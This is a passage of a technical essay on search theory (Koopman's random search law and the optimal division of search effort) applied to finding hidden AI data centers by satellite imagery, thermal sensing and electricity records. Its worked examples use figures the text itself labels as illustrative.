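In that model, a single pass at distance x misses the target with probability exp(−W²/(4πx²)). A target among many parallel tracks also has some chance of being seen from the farther ones. If the looks are independent, the chances of a miss multiply, so the exponents add. Forrest carries out the sum for a large number of tracks with spacing S. In terms of coverage, a target at distance x from the nearest track is found with probability

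p(x) = 1 − exp(−πz² / (4 sin²(πx/S))).

At a coverage of 1, a target directly under a track is certain to be found, while one midway between two tracks has a chance of only 0.54. Averaging over all positions between the tracks gives

P = erf(√π z/2),

where erf is the error function, a standard function related to the normal distribution.

| Coverage | Perfect strips | Parallel tracks, inverse cube | Random search |
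|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

The differences are clearer in the coverage needed to reach a given P. Frost's guide to Koopman's theory gives these figures for a P of 0.79. The perfect sensor needs a coverage of 0.79, the inverse cube sensor 1.0, and random search 1.56, nearly twice as much as the perfect sensor. The gap widens at higher P. To reach 0.95, an inverse cube sensor on parallel tracks needs a coverage of about 1.56 and random search needs 3.

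Order helps less when the sensor is weak. Take a sensor that finds a fraction M of the targets anywhere within its range and none beyond it. On evenly spaced parallel tracks, once its strips cover the region a whole number of times, it achieves

P = 1 − (1 − M)^(z/M).

This is the expression from the derivation of the random search law, with z/M in place of n. At a coverage of 1, the sensor passes over everything twice if M is 0.5, and P is 0.75. If M is 0.25, it makes four passes, and P is 0.68. As M shrinks, P approaches 0.63, the value for random search, even though the tracks are straight and evenly spaced.

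A satellite survey may be in this position. If analysts recognize only 20% of the hidden facilities in each complete set of images (an invented figure), a coverage of 1 requires five sets. If the five looks are independent, P is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. The random search law gives 0.63, which is only four percentage points lower.

### Why planners treat the law as a cautious estimate

Koopman placed all actual situations between the definite range curve and the random search curve, with the inverse cube curve near the middle. *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets*, a study of people looking for a target on a workstation display, similarly brackets its results between exhaustive search and memory-free search.

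Real searches tend toward the random end of this range. An aircraft strays from its intended line, and a life raft is not quite where the planner thinks. Frost deals with both errors by averaging the lateral range curve over them. The averaged curve has the same area, so W does not change, but it is lower and wider, like that of a weaker sensor with a longer range. His rule of thumb is to use the random search curve once the standard deviation of the sideways error is as large as W. Errors of that size are common in rescue work, especially in searches from aircraft. Coast Guard experiments suggest that bad weather and tired crews flatten the lateral range curve and reduce W.

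In Morse's view, parallel tracks do no better than random search as soon as random deflections disorganize them to any extent. Frost's averaging suggests a more gradual decline. Morse still advises planners to fly parallel tracks whenever they can, and points out that even random tracks take a fair amount of planning if they are to cover a region evenly.

Navigation errors give little reason to apply the law to satellite searches. A data center does not drift, and a satellite's operators know where its camera was pointing to within a tiny fraction of an image's width. If the random search curve fits a satellite search, a low recognition probability is the more likely reason, as in the example of the five sets of images.

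The law is no longer a conservative estimate of the chance of detection when the errors are systematic. Suppose a searcher with a perfect sensor covers one half of a region twice and never visits the other half. The coverage is 1 and the law gives 0.63, but the true probability is 0.50. If the searcher doubles the effort in the same half, the law gives 0.86, although the true probability is still 0.50. Frost warns of a similar error at sea, where crews often fly patterns designed for a stationary object while the object drifts. The area they cover relative to the object may then be very different from the one planned, which can disastrously reduce the chance of success.

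A search for facilities could make the same mistake even if nothing moves. If analysts order images mainly of industrial parks, extra images increase the average coverage of the country but don't help find a data center built in a disused mine. The law also gives too high a probability if analysts overestimate W or the target is outside A.

Whether a low estimate is useful also depends on the decision. An analyst arguing that a facility is absent should prefer to understate P, since overstating it would make an empty search look like stronger evidence than it is. A planner who budgets from the same low estimate may pay for far more searching than an orderly search needs. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, De Guenin (1961) considered the exponential form fairly realistic for many military applications but saw definite drawbacks in others, and he worked out how to divide effort without assuming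 that form.

### Diminishing returns without memory

Under the random search law, the first unit of coverage finds the target with probability 0.63. The second adds 0.23, the third 0.09 and the fourth 0.03. The gains shrink because each unit removes 63% of the remaining chance of a miss. A coverage of 0.69 halves the chance of a miss.

The diminishing returns do not mean that the search is getting worse. If the target is in the region and three units of coverage have failed to find it, the fourth has a 63% chance of finding it, exactly as the first did. This is what it means for the law to have no memory. The fourth unit adds only 0.03 to the total because, in 95 cases out of 100, the first three units would already have succeeded. (A searcher who is unsure whether the target exists should be less hopeful after three failures, but that is because the target may not be there.)

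In an orderly search, the chance of finding the target in the next part of the region rises as the search continues without success. A perfect sensor that has swept 90% of a region without finding the target has a 50% chance of finding it in the next 5%, because the target must be in the remaining 10%. On average, an orderly search with a perfect sensor finds the target after a coverage of 0.5, while random search takes a coverage of 1.

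The lack of memory makes random searches easy to combine. Two searches with coverages z₁ and z₂ both miss with probability exp(−z₁) × exp(−z₂) = exp(−(z₁ + z₂)), so a planner can add up the coverages without asking who searched first or along which tracks. For parallel tracks this information matters. Suppose an inverse cube sensor has reached a P of 0.79 at a coverage of 1, and the planner can afford the same amount again. If the second looks are independent of the first:

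- flying the same tracks again raises P to 0.92;
- placing a second set of parallel tracks without regard to the first raises it to 0.96;
- running the second set midway between the first raises it to 0.99.

The random search law gives a detection probability of 0.86 for a total coverage of 2 in all three cases. It is therefore convenient for an analyst working from old search records who knows how much effort went in but not exactly where. The analyst still needs some assurance that the searchers did not all skip the same places.

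### Testing whether the law fits a facility search

Before using the law to search for a hidden data center, a planner should know what W, L and A correspond to in that search and whether successive looks are independent.

An aerial survey passes the first part of this test fairly easily. The earlier example of images 10 km wide used an invented W of 2 km. If the aircraft flies 20,000 km (L) over a country of 40,000 km² (A), also invented figures, the coverage WL/A is 1 and the law gives a detection probability of 0.63.

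A should include everywhere the facility could be, which may be a larger area than the aircraft can conveniently reach. A planner might halve A by leaving out land far from any large power line. The same amount of flying would then raise the coverage from 1 to 2 and P from 0.63 to 0.86. If there is a 10% chance that the owner has built on the excluded land, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.86 = 0.78, which is still better than 0.63. If the chance is 30%, the overall probability falls to 0.61, and searching the whole area would have been slightly better.

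Other searches need different quantities. In Morse's bookcase, the number of books replaces A, and the number the reader can effectively scan in the time available replaces WL. A list of candidate sites is similar, except that an inspector can cross off each building after visiting it, so there is no reason to choose the next one at random. When the information comes from engineers or suppliers who may talk, there is no track or area, so a planner would have to estimate a detection rate directly.

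Independence is the hardest condition to establish, but a planner can check it by surveying known facilities twice. Suppose there are 100 known facilities and the first survey finds 30. If the second survey is independent and equally good, it should find about 30% of the 70 that the first missed, or 21. If it finds only 5 of those, the two surveys have found 35 facilities instead of the expected 51, and adding their coverages would overstate the chance of finding a hidden one. Both surveys may have missed the same facilities because they used the same sensor in the same season, in which case changing the sensor or the season might help. Or most of the remaining facilities may look like ordinary warehouses from the air, in which case a third survey of the same kind would find very few of them.

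## Dividing search effort over a stationary target's possible locations

The random search law applies to one region searched evenly. Most planners have several places to search, some more likely than others to contain the target, and must decide how to divide their effort among them. Koopman solved this problem for the exponential law in the 1940s. His solution is a logarithmic rule, which Morse (1977), in *Solution of the Retiring Search Problem*, called the most important of the wartime search formulas.

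### Koopman's problem and its solution

Let pᵢ be the probability that the target is in region i, and let eᵢ be the effort spent there, out of a total of E. One unit of effort in region i produces a coverage of aᵢ. If effort is track length, aᵢ is the sweep width in that region divided by the region's area, so it is high where the region is small or the target is easy to see. Under the random search law, the planner has to choose the efforts that maximize

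P = p₁(1 − exp(−a₁e₁)) + … + pₙ(1 − exp(−aₙeₙ)),

given that they add up to E and none of them is negative.

A Lagrange multiplier turns this into a set of separate problems. Imagine that the searcher pays a price λ, measured in probability of detection, for every unit of effort. Searching region i is then worth pᵢ(1 − exp(−aᵢeᵢ)) − λeᵢ, and the planner can maximize this for one region without thinking about the others. A little more effort changes the value at a rate of pᵢaᵢ exp(−aᵢeᵢ) − λ per unit. If pᵢaᵢ is no higher than λ, this rate is never positive, and the region should get nothing. Otherwise the value peaks when the rate has fallen to zero, which happens at

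eᵢ = (1/aᵢ) ln(pᵢaᵢ/λ).

The searcher looks wherever the location probability times the sensor's effectiveness exceeds a threshold, λ. The coverage at each of those locations is the logarithm of the ratio of that product to λ. A high λ results in little search effort, so the planner lowers λ until the efforts add up to the available total, E.

Richardson gives a short proof that no other plan does better. Suppose this plan has detection probability P*, and a rival plan has detection probability P′ and total effort E′, where E′ is at most E. In each region, this plan maximizes detection probability minus λ times effort, so P* − λE is at least P′ − λE′. Therefore P* − P′ is at least λ(E − E′), which is never negative. The proof doesn't use the exponential form, so it also covers other detection functions.

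The marginal return, pᵢaᵢ exp(−aᵢeᵢ), is the rate at which P increases as effort is added in region i. Under the optimal plan, it equals λ in every region searched and is no higher than λ anywhere else. If two searched regions had different returns, the planner could raise P by moving some effort from the region with the lower return to the one with the higher return.

When the sweep width is the same everywhere, comparing the products pᵢaᵢ amounts to comparing probability per square kilometer. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives Koopman's two-region solution in this form. Suppose a target is equally likely to be in a district of 1,000 km² or one of 4,000 km² (invented figures). The smaller district has four times the probability density, so it gets all the effort until coverage there reaches ln 4 ≈ 1.39. After that, the searcher divides further effort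 between the two districts, keeping coverage in the smaller one 1.39 higher.

Less obviously, a searcher may start where the sensor finds the target more easily but eventually spend more effort where detection is harder. Liang Hong gives an example in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* where the target is equally likely to be in either of two cells, but a unit of effort produces twice as much coverage in the easier cell. The searcher starts in the easier cell. After 0.35 units, two thirds of any further effort goes to the harder cell, because the same coverage takes twice as much effort there. Once the total passes 1.39 units, the harder cell has received more effort than the easier one.

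The same mathematics applies to splitting any limited effort between related tasks, and Koopman (1953) presented it in that general form in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*. Charnes and Cooper (1958) recast the search problem as a convex programming problem, which made it suitable for computers.

### An example with three regions

Suppose three regions of equal size have location probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that one unit of effort produces a coverage of 1 in any of them. The searcher has 2 units. (All these figures are illustrations.) If regions 1 and 2 share the effort, then

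ln(0.6/λ) + ln(0.3/λ) = 2,

which gives λ = 0.156. The marginal return in region 3 is at most 0.1, so that region gets nothing. Region 1 gets 1.35 units and region 2 gets 0.65, and the probability of detection is

P = 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.59.

An equal split gives 0.49.

With less effort available, the searcher would have searched only region 1, where the return starts at 0.6. After ln 2 = 0.69 units of effort, this return has fallen to 0.3, the same as in region 2, and the searcher divides further effort evenly between the two regions. The searcher starts on region 3 when total effort reaches ln 6 + ln 3 = 2.89, because the returns in regions 1 and 2 have then both fallen to 0.1.

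Planners don't need to follow the logarithmic rule exactly to get most of the benefit. In *An Introduction to Search Theory*, Braga (1974) compares six ways of dividing a two-hour flight among four equal cells with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The flight is long enough for an average coverage of 0.5. Searching only the most likely cell gives a detection probability of 0.35, and an even split gives 0.39. The other four plans favor the more likely cells in various ways and give between 0.44 and 0.45. The logarithmic rule gives 0.456. A planner with rough probabilities therefore loses little by using a rough version of the rule, as long as the probabilities are not badly wrong.

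The best plan can change if the searcher also succeeds by correctly guessing the target's location after failing to find it, which Richardson calls a whereabouts search. Joseph Kadane showed that in many such cases the searcher should search every cell except the most likely one, and guess that cell if the search finds nothing. In the three-region example, this means spending the 2 units on regions 2 and 3. The chance of finding the target there is 0.27, and guessing region 1 adds 0.6, for a total of 0.87. Following the detection plan and then guessing would succeed with probability 0.74. The whereabouts plan suits a searcher who is sure the target exists and only has to name its location, but not a verifier who has to show other governments an actual facility.

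### Probabilities that vary smoothly over a map

Location probabilities often fall away gradually from a best guess. Richardson sets out Koopman's solution for a circular normal distribution, a bell-shaped hill of probability whose width depends on its standard deviation σ. If E is now the area effectively swept and u = √(E/(πσ²)), the best coverage at distance r from the center is

z(r) = u − r²/(2σ²),

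out to the distance where this reaches zero, and nothing beyond. The probability of detection is P = 1 − (1 + u)exp(−u).

If σ is 10 km, sweeping 314 km² makes u equal to 1. The searcher then covers a disk of radius 14 km, with a coverage of 1 at the center, and P is 0.26. Quadrupling the effort raises P to 0.59 but increases the radius to only 20 km, because much of the effort goes into searching the middle again. Doubling the radius takes sixteen times the effort. A planner can approximate this plan with a series of overlapping searches, each wider than the last. Richardson remarks that optimal plans typically search the most likely areas repeatedly.

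### Other detection functions

De Guenin, who worked for the oil company Esso Standard in Paris, extended the theory in 1961 to detection functions that are not exponential. Engler mentions mining and oil exploration as uses for which the exponential form is invalid. If bᵢ is the detection function in region i and bᵢ′ its slope, the condition for an optimum becomes

pᵢbᵢ′(eᵢ) = λ

wherever the searcher spends effort, and pᵢbᵢ′(0) ≤ λ wherever the searcher spends none. This is again the rule of equal marginal returns, without the logarithm, which came from the exponential law. To use it, a planner picks a trial value of λ, finds the effort at which each region's return falls to that value, adds up the efforts and adjusts λ until the total is right.

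The method works directly for detection functions that later authors call regular. A regular function is zero when effort is zero, and its slope is continuous, positive and always falling. The formula for parallel tracks with an inverse cube sensor, P = erf(√π z/2), is regular. Its slope is exp(−πz²/4), so when regions are of equal size, the best coverage of region i is √((4/π) ln(pᵢ/λ)). Perfect strips are a borderline case because the slope of their detection function stays constant until coverage reaches 1 and then drops to zero, so the searcher should finish the most likely region before starting the next.

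For the three-region example with 2 units of effort, the results are as follows.

| Detection function | Best effort in regions 1, 2, 3 | P | P with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1.35, 0.65, 0 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Parallel tracks, inverse cube | 1.22, 0.78, 0 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Perfect strips | 1, 1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

A more orderly search divides the effort more evenly between regions 1 and 2, because less of region 1 has to be searched again. Region 3 gets no effort in any of the three cases.

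### Plans that are optimal at every moment

A planner often doesn't know when the search will have to stop. The best plan is then a uniformly optimal one, which has the highest possible probability of detection at every moment, according to the searcher's own location distribution. The logarithmic rule provides such a plan because the effort in each region never falls as E grows. In the example, the searcher works in region 1 until total effort reaches 0.69, in regions 1 and 2 until it reaches 2.89, and in all three after that.

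A uniformly optimal plan also minimizes the average effort needed to find the target, because that average is the area under the curve of 1 − P against effort, and the plan keeps the curve as low as possible at every level of effort. For the three regions, the average is 2.5 units, compared with 3 for a searcher who always splits the effort equally.

The searcher also does not need to revise the plan after a failure. If 2 units of effort have found nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the probabilities of regions 1 and 2 to 0.38 each and raises that of region 3 to 0.24. A new plan based on these probabilities would divide the next 0.89 units equally between regions 1 and 2 and then start searching region 3, at a total of 2.89 units, as in the original plan. Engler reports that Koopman had noticed this property in 1946 and that Dobbie later worked out sufficient conditions for it. The property depends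 on the search providing no information before it succeeds, other than that it has failed so far. If a search also turns up clues, such as a customs record that points to region 3, the planner should use them.

Some detection functions have no uniformly optimal plan. Suppose a target is at site A with probability 0.6 and at site B with probability 0.4, and analysts need one image to recognize B but two to recognize A. If the searcher can take only one image, the best choice is B, and P is 0.4. With two images, the best choice is to take both of A, and P is 0.6. A searcher who images B first cannot reach 0.6 with the second image, so no single sequence is best both after one image and after two.

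The problem arises because the returns at site A increase before they diminish. For separate cells, a uniformly optimal plan exists if every detection function starts at zero, is continuous, and rises at a rate that never increases. The conditions are weaker when the searcher can divide effort as finely as desired over a continuous area. The detection function must then start at zero, rise, and be continuous from the right, but it may jump upward. Roughly, a searcher who gains nothing from a thin spread of effort can search part of the area thoroughly and leave the rest for later, which isn't possible with a single building. Hong credits the first sufficient conditions to Vadim Arkin, in 1964, and the more general ones to Stone. Arkin's separate note, *A Problem of Optimum Distribution of Search Effort* (1964), gives explicit formulas for a point hidden in one of countably many cells, including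 one for the average duration of the search.

### Separate sites and separate looks

Sometimes a searcher cannot divide effort finely, because it comes in whole units such as one image or one visit. Let gᵢ be the chance that a single look at site i finds the target if it is there, and let cᵢ be the cost of a look. The searcher should look next at the site with the highest chance of success per unit of cost,

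pᵢgᵢ/cᵢ.

If the look fails, the searcher multiplies that site's pᵢ by 1 − gᵢ, rescales all the probabilities to add up to one, and applies the rule again.

Comparing two search orders shows why the ratio is the right measure. Suppose looks at sites A and B succeed with probabilities s_A and s_B, as assessed before either look. If the searcher starts with A, they always spend c_A, and spend c_B only if the look at A fails, so the expected cost is c_A + (1 − s_A)c_B. If they start with B, it is c_B + (1 − s_B)c_A. The expected cost is lower with A first whenever s_A/c_A is greater than s_B/c_B.

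In Braga's simplest example, the target is in cell 1 with probability 0.8 or cell 2 with probability 0.2, and a look in the correct cell has a 60% chance of finding it. The searcher looks first in cell 1. If that look fails, the probability that the target is in cell 1 drops to about 0.62, which is still higher than for cell 2, so the searcher looks in cell 1 again. Two looks in cell 1 find the target with probability 0.67, compared with 0.60 for one look in each cell. If the second look also fails, the probability for cell 1 drops to 0.39, and the searcher should move to cell 2.

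Differences in cost can change the best search order. If a look in cell 1 cost five times as much as one in cell 2, the chance of success per unit of cost would be 0.48/5 = 0.096 in cell 1 and 0.12 in cell 2. The searcher should then start in cell 2, although the target is four times as likely to be in cell 1. For the same reason, it can be worth checking an unlikely site first if that takes only a satellite image and checking a likelier one takes a team of inspectors.

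Richardson credits Chew with an early solution, in 1967, for independent looks of equal cost. Kadane's result covers looks that are not independent, provided each further look at a site adds less than the one before. The rule minimizes the expected cost of finding the target, but when looks have different costs, it can fail to maximize the chance of finding the target on a fixed budget. Suppose a visit to site A succeeds with probability 0.5 and costs 3, a visit to site B succeeds with probability 0.3 and costs 1, and a second visit to either would be pointless. B has the higher ratio of probability to cost, so a searcher following the rule starts there. With a budget of exactly 3, that leaves too little to visit A, and the chance of success is 0.3 instead of 0.5.

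The rule also leaves out the effort of moving between sites. Richardson wrote in 1986 that problems with such "switching costs" remained intractable, despite some recent progress. When candidate sites are spread across a large country, it may be sensible to search all the candidate buildings in one city before flying to the next, even if a few rank low.

### The searcher's probabilities and the true ones

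The optimal P of 0.59 in the three-region example is an average over the searcher's own location distribution. Hong calls this average the subjective detection probability. The target is in only one place, and the true detection probability is the value of the detection function there, given the effort the searcher puts there. The table gives both probabilities for four ways of allocating the 2 units of effort.

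| Effort in regions 1, 2, 3 | True, if in region 1 | True, if in region 2 | True, if in region 3 | Subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35, 0.65, 0 (optimal) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 (proportional) | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 (equal) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2, 0, 0 (region 1 only) | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |

The optimal plan has no chance of finding a target in region 3. It does well if the target is in region 1, although searching only region 1 would do better. The true and subjective probabilities always agree when all locations are equally likely and equally easy to search, because the searcher then treats them alike.

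Hong gives a similar example with two cells, where the searcher assigns cell 1 a probability of 2/3 and the target is in fact there. A rival plan puts more effort into cell 1 than the optimal plan does. With 2 units of effort, Hong's formulas give a subjective probability of finding the target of 0.63 under the rival plan and 0.65 under the optimal plan, but the true probability is 0.82 under the rival plan and 0.74 under the optimal plan. But this comparison relies on hindsight. If the target had been in cell 2, the probability of finding it would have been 0.26 under the rival plan and 0.48 under the optimal plan.

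When analysts disagree about where the target is, a planner can average their location probabilities and find the best plan for the average, or find the best plan for each analyst and average the plans. Averaging the probabilities is always at least as good when judged by the averaged probabilities, but Hong shows that averaging the plans can give a higher true probability of finding the target. Suppose one analyst gives cell 1 a probability of 0.9, the other gives it 0.5, and there are 3 units of effort. If the target is in cell 1, averaging the plans finds it with probability 0.87, compared with 0.85 for averaging the probabilities. If it is in cell 2, the figures are 0.61 and 0.66. The difference is small in this example, and the better method depends on where the target is.

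Hong shows that maximizing the true probability instead would mean putting all the effort on the target's actual location at every moment, but the searcher doesn't know that location. He therefore doesn't consider the gap a defect of the uniformly optimal plan. A planner who distrusts the location distribution can still hedge. In the table, the proportional plan lowers the subjective probability by less than two percentage points and raises the chance of finding a target in region 3 from 0 to 0.18.

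Hong's proof that the true detection probability of a uniformly optimal plan approaches 1 as the search goes on depends on four conditions:

- The detection function is regular.
- Enough effort at any one place would find a target there with a probability as close to 1 as desired.
- The target's true location is among those the searcher considers possible.
- Total effort grows without limit.

The second condition fails for a facility that no amount of the same kind of searching would reveal. If analysts would recognize a certain type of site only 40% of the time even with unlimited images, the probability of detection levels off at 0.4. The third condition fails if the data center is somewhere the planner left off the map, because no one will search there.

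Even when all four conditions hold, the probability of detection can approach 1 very slowly. In the three-region example, total effort must reach about 5 units before a target in region 3 has an even chance of being found, compared with 2.1 units under an equal split. If the searcher had given region 3 a probability of 0.001 and region 2 a probability of 0.399, the 5 units would rise to about 14.5.

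### A target that does not respond to the plan

All of these results are for one-sided problems, in which the target does not choose its location in response to the search plan. Hohzaki contrasts this classical work with later models in which the target is an active competitor.

If the owner of a hidden data center knew the plan in the example, they would build in region 3, where the true probability of detection would be zero, although the searcher would still calculate 0.59. Splitting the 2 units equally is the only plan that gives a 0.49 chance of detection wherever the owner builds, since any other division leaves at least one region with less effort.

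Keeping the plan secret helps, but an owner can still guess which regions fall below the threshold if the searcher's probabilities are based on public information, such as where the large power lines run.

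## Satellite searches for data centers

A satellite survey can cover a whole country, so an owner gains less from guessing which regions a search plan leaves out. An imaging satellite captures a long strip of ground on each pass. The width of the strip, called the swath, takes the place of sweep width, and the length of the pass takes the place of track length. Satellites follow known orbits and buildings stay where they are, so operators can lay the strips side by side until they cover the country. If the search still fails, the most likely reason is that someone saw the data center in an image and mistook it for something else.

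### Share imaged times recognition probability

Let c be the share of the country for which analysts have at least one usable image, and let r be the recognition probability, the chance that they identify a visible facility as what it is. Then

P = c × r.

Images spoiled by cloud or smoke don't count as usable. If the facility is more likely to be in some places than in others, c should be the probability, under the searcher's location distribution, that the usable images cover the facility's location.

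The invented survey described earlier has a swath of 10 km, a country of 40,000 km² and a recognition probability of 20%. After 4,000 km of track, the searcher has imaged the whole country once and P is 0.2. The random search law gives nearly the same value, 0.18. After 20,000 km, enough to image the country five times, the law gives 0.63, but P is still 0.2 if the last four sets of images show the analysts nothing new.

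Once c is high, better recognition raises P much more than wider coverage does. Suppose c is 0.95 and r is 0.4, so that P is 0.38. Imaging the missing 5% of the country raises P to only 0.40, whereas increasing r to 0.6 raises P to 0.57.

The main obstacle to photographing a whole country is cost. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At $15, one complete set would cost $600,000 for the invented country and about $144 million for China. A government could afford that, though perhaps not every month. Images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are free, but each pixel is 10 meters across, and the study recommends pixels of 50 centimeters or less for identifying a data center's equipment. A planner could therefore use the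 free images to find cleared land and large new buildings, and buy sharper images of only those places. This would cost far less, but it would miss a data center installed in an existing building.

The recognition probability also differs from one facility to another. It is higher for a campus covering a square kilometer than for a shipping container, and lower for either if the owner has disguised it. A planner therefore needs a separate r for each combination of size and concealment. (Averaging r over a mixture of well-hidden and badly hidden facilities causes problems of its own.)

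### Why more images of the same roof add little

An analyst who misses a data center because of a temporary problem, such as haze or a long shadow, may recognize it in the next image. Another image won't help if the building always looks like a warehouse from above.

Let m be the fraction of facilities that nobody could recognize in any image of this kind, and let t be the chance that a passing cause spoils a single image of one of the others. If the passing causes are independent, then after n images of every site

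P = (1 − m)(1 − tⁿ).

If m is 0.5 and t is 0.4, both invented values, then P is 0.30 for a single image. A planner who knew only this result and treated each image as an independent look would expect far too much from later images.

| Images of each site | P if all looks are independent | P if half the sites are unrecognizable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
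| 5 | 0.83 | 0.49 |

The last column levels off at 0.5. To do better, the searcher needs different evidence, perhaps from a heat sensor or an old picture taken before the building had a roof.

### What analysts look for

Epoch AI distinguishes modern AI data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. Construction and heat provide further evidence.

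Cooling equipment is the most informative feature because it also indicates the facility's size. Cooling towers have fans several feet across. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many smaller fans, which analysts can count only in images with pixels of about 30 centimeters or less. Epoch AI estimates each unit's cooling capacity from its type and the size and number of its fans. It then multiplies by the number of units and divides by an allowance for heat from other sources to get the power used by the computing hardware. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven towers with two 5.5-meter fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 MW of cooling, compared with about 212 MW calculated from the cooling water flow stated in a permit.

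Such estimates depend on identifying the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the team first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Some large sites have no visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, the largest known AI data center by power, has 1,037 MW of computing power and, like many Amazon data centers, no external cooling infrastructure. An analyst who relied on spotting rooftop fans would reject it, even though it has a hundred times the power of the smallest facilities that satellites are supposed to find reliably. Epoch AI recognizes Amazon buildings by comparing them with other Amazon buildings. This works for a company with a standard design, but a secret project might have no other examples to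 compare. Epoch AI expects designs without visible cooling to become less viable as chips pack more power into the same space.

The power supply is often easier to see. Backup generators are usually rectangular units in a row beside the building. Substations in the United States look like gray slabs covered with boxes and cables, while those in China and the United Arab Emirates are often inside buildings.

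The Federation of American Scientists study applies these criteria to xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had marked two of the site's substations on a public satellite image, with capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW. A third substation was about as large as the 150 MW one, so the study inferred that it could supply about the same amount, which agrees with the utility's announcement of a further 150 MW for the site. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at a site with permits for 15, and a satellite image from October showed 12. These are useful checks on a declared facility but weaker evidence about searching, because the analyst already knew the address and what the building was.

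### Construction and heat

A building site changes from month to month, so images taken on different dates provide new information. It can also reveal what the roof will later cover. The study notes that open foundations may show where the rows of computer racks are to go. For a facility that is recognizable only while it is being built,

P = (chance of a usable image during the work) × (chance that analysts recognize what the work is for).

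The first factor can be high even in a cloudy country. Suppose the interior stays open to the sky for six months, a satellite takes one picture a month, and cloud spoils 60% of the pictures (invented figures). The chance of at least one clear picture is 1 − 0.6⁶ = 0.95. Assuming independence is reasonable here because cloud cover in one month is a poor predictor of cloud cover in the next. Analysts can also search backward through archives, which wartime air crews could not do, so they can look for construction that began before an agreement took effect.

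The second factor is harder to establish. The study's other case is a 100 MW data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, which the developer Khazna announced in October 2024. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement already shows the outline of the site. Satellite images were also better evidence of progress than the company's press release. Khazna said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. But an image from May 2024 shows little more than white storage units and two fenced construction yards. Without the announcement, an analyst would have had no particular reason to suspect a data center.

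The study concludes that satellite photographs are good for tracking construction but not well suited to finding unknown data centers. Even the largest data centers may have buildings too generic to identify without already knowing where they are.

Heat is harder to hide than a rooftop feature, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Scher and Thiergart suggest searching infrared images for buildings whose temperature varies little throughout the day, since the chips and their cooling run constantly. They consider this feasible within a year.

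Low resolution has been an obstacle to finding data centers by their heat. A pixel from the thermal sensor on the Landsat 8 satellite covers about 10,000 m², while a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents may need only about 2,000 m², so its heat would blend with that of its neighbors. The company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image with 3.5-meter pixels, about 160 of which would fit on such a building. SatVu says the image shows cooling systems, substations and other heavily loaded equipment operating at a data center in Rockdale, Texas. But the Rockdale site mines bitcoin, and other machines produce the same heat as AI chips, so heat can indicate that a building uses a lot of power but not that it houses AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think visible-light images are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds.

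### How recognition falls with size

Koopmanschap and Barten compare hidden facilities of three sizes with the ordinary buildings analysts might mistake for them. Smaller facilities use cooling equipment that is more common elsewhere.

| H100-equivalents | Cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | cooling towers or a large chiller plant | cooling towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², but 3% of the rest |
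| 1,000 | air-cooled chillers | central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of all floor space |
| 100 | packaged air-conditioning units | on 43% of buildings, with 58% of all floor space |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents is conspicuous because it needs a lot of cooling for a small building. Cooling towers become economic only above 5 to 10 MW, and a row of them beside a 2,000 m² building is unusual. But in a hypothetical country with a million buildings of up to 18,500 m², 3% of them, or 30,000, would have a cooling tower. Analysts would have to judge the size of the equipment as well as its presence, and some of the 30,000 would need a closer look.

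The chillers at a data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents could belong to a hospital, a hotel or a supermarket. A data center with 100 has no distinctive sign outside. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures from the side, which helps somewhat with data centers of about 1,000 H100-equivalents, but these pictures also show only the exterior. A state can also close its airspace to aircraft and drones.

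Electricity records also become less useful as data centers get smaller. A data center draws power at a nearly constant rate day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. The electricity company can see a constant 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw power this way. A US government count found 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. At 1 MW, a data center resembles a large hospital or a cold store, and at 0.1 MW it resembles millions of ordinary customers. Searching these records also requires the electricity company's cooperation, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in them.

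Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and electricity records as independent ways of finding a facility. Under that assumption, if each method had a 50% chance of finding it, the two together would have a 75% chance. Independence seems reasonable for undisguised buildings but doubtful for hidden ones, since an owner who disguises the roof has every reason to conceal the power supply too. If both methods miss the same facilities, the combined chance could be as low as 50%.

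They judge that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, primarily by satellite, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. This figure will rise as chips become more efficient, because analysts recognize the equipment needed for about 10 MW. With chips as efficient as those projected for Meta's Hyperion site in 2028, a 10 MW facility would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents.

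### What a perfect score supports

The 10 MW figure is based on a single open test, Joshua Clymer's 2025 *Data Center Classifier*. Koopmanschap and Barten report that his image classifier found every facility above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

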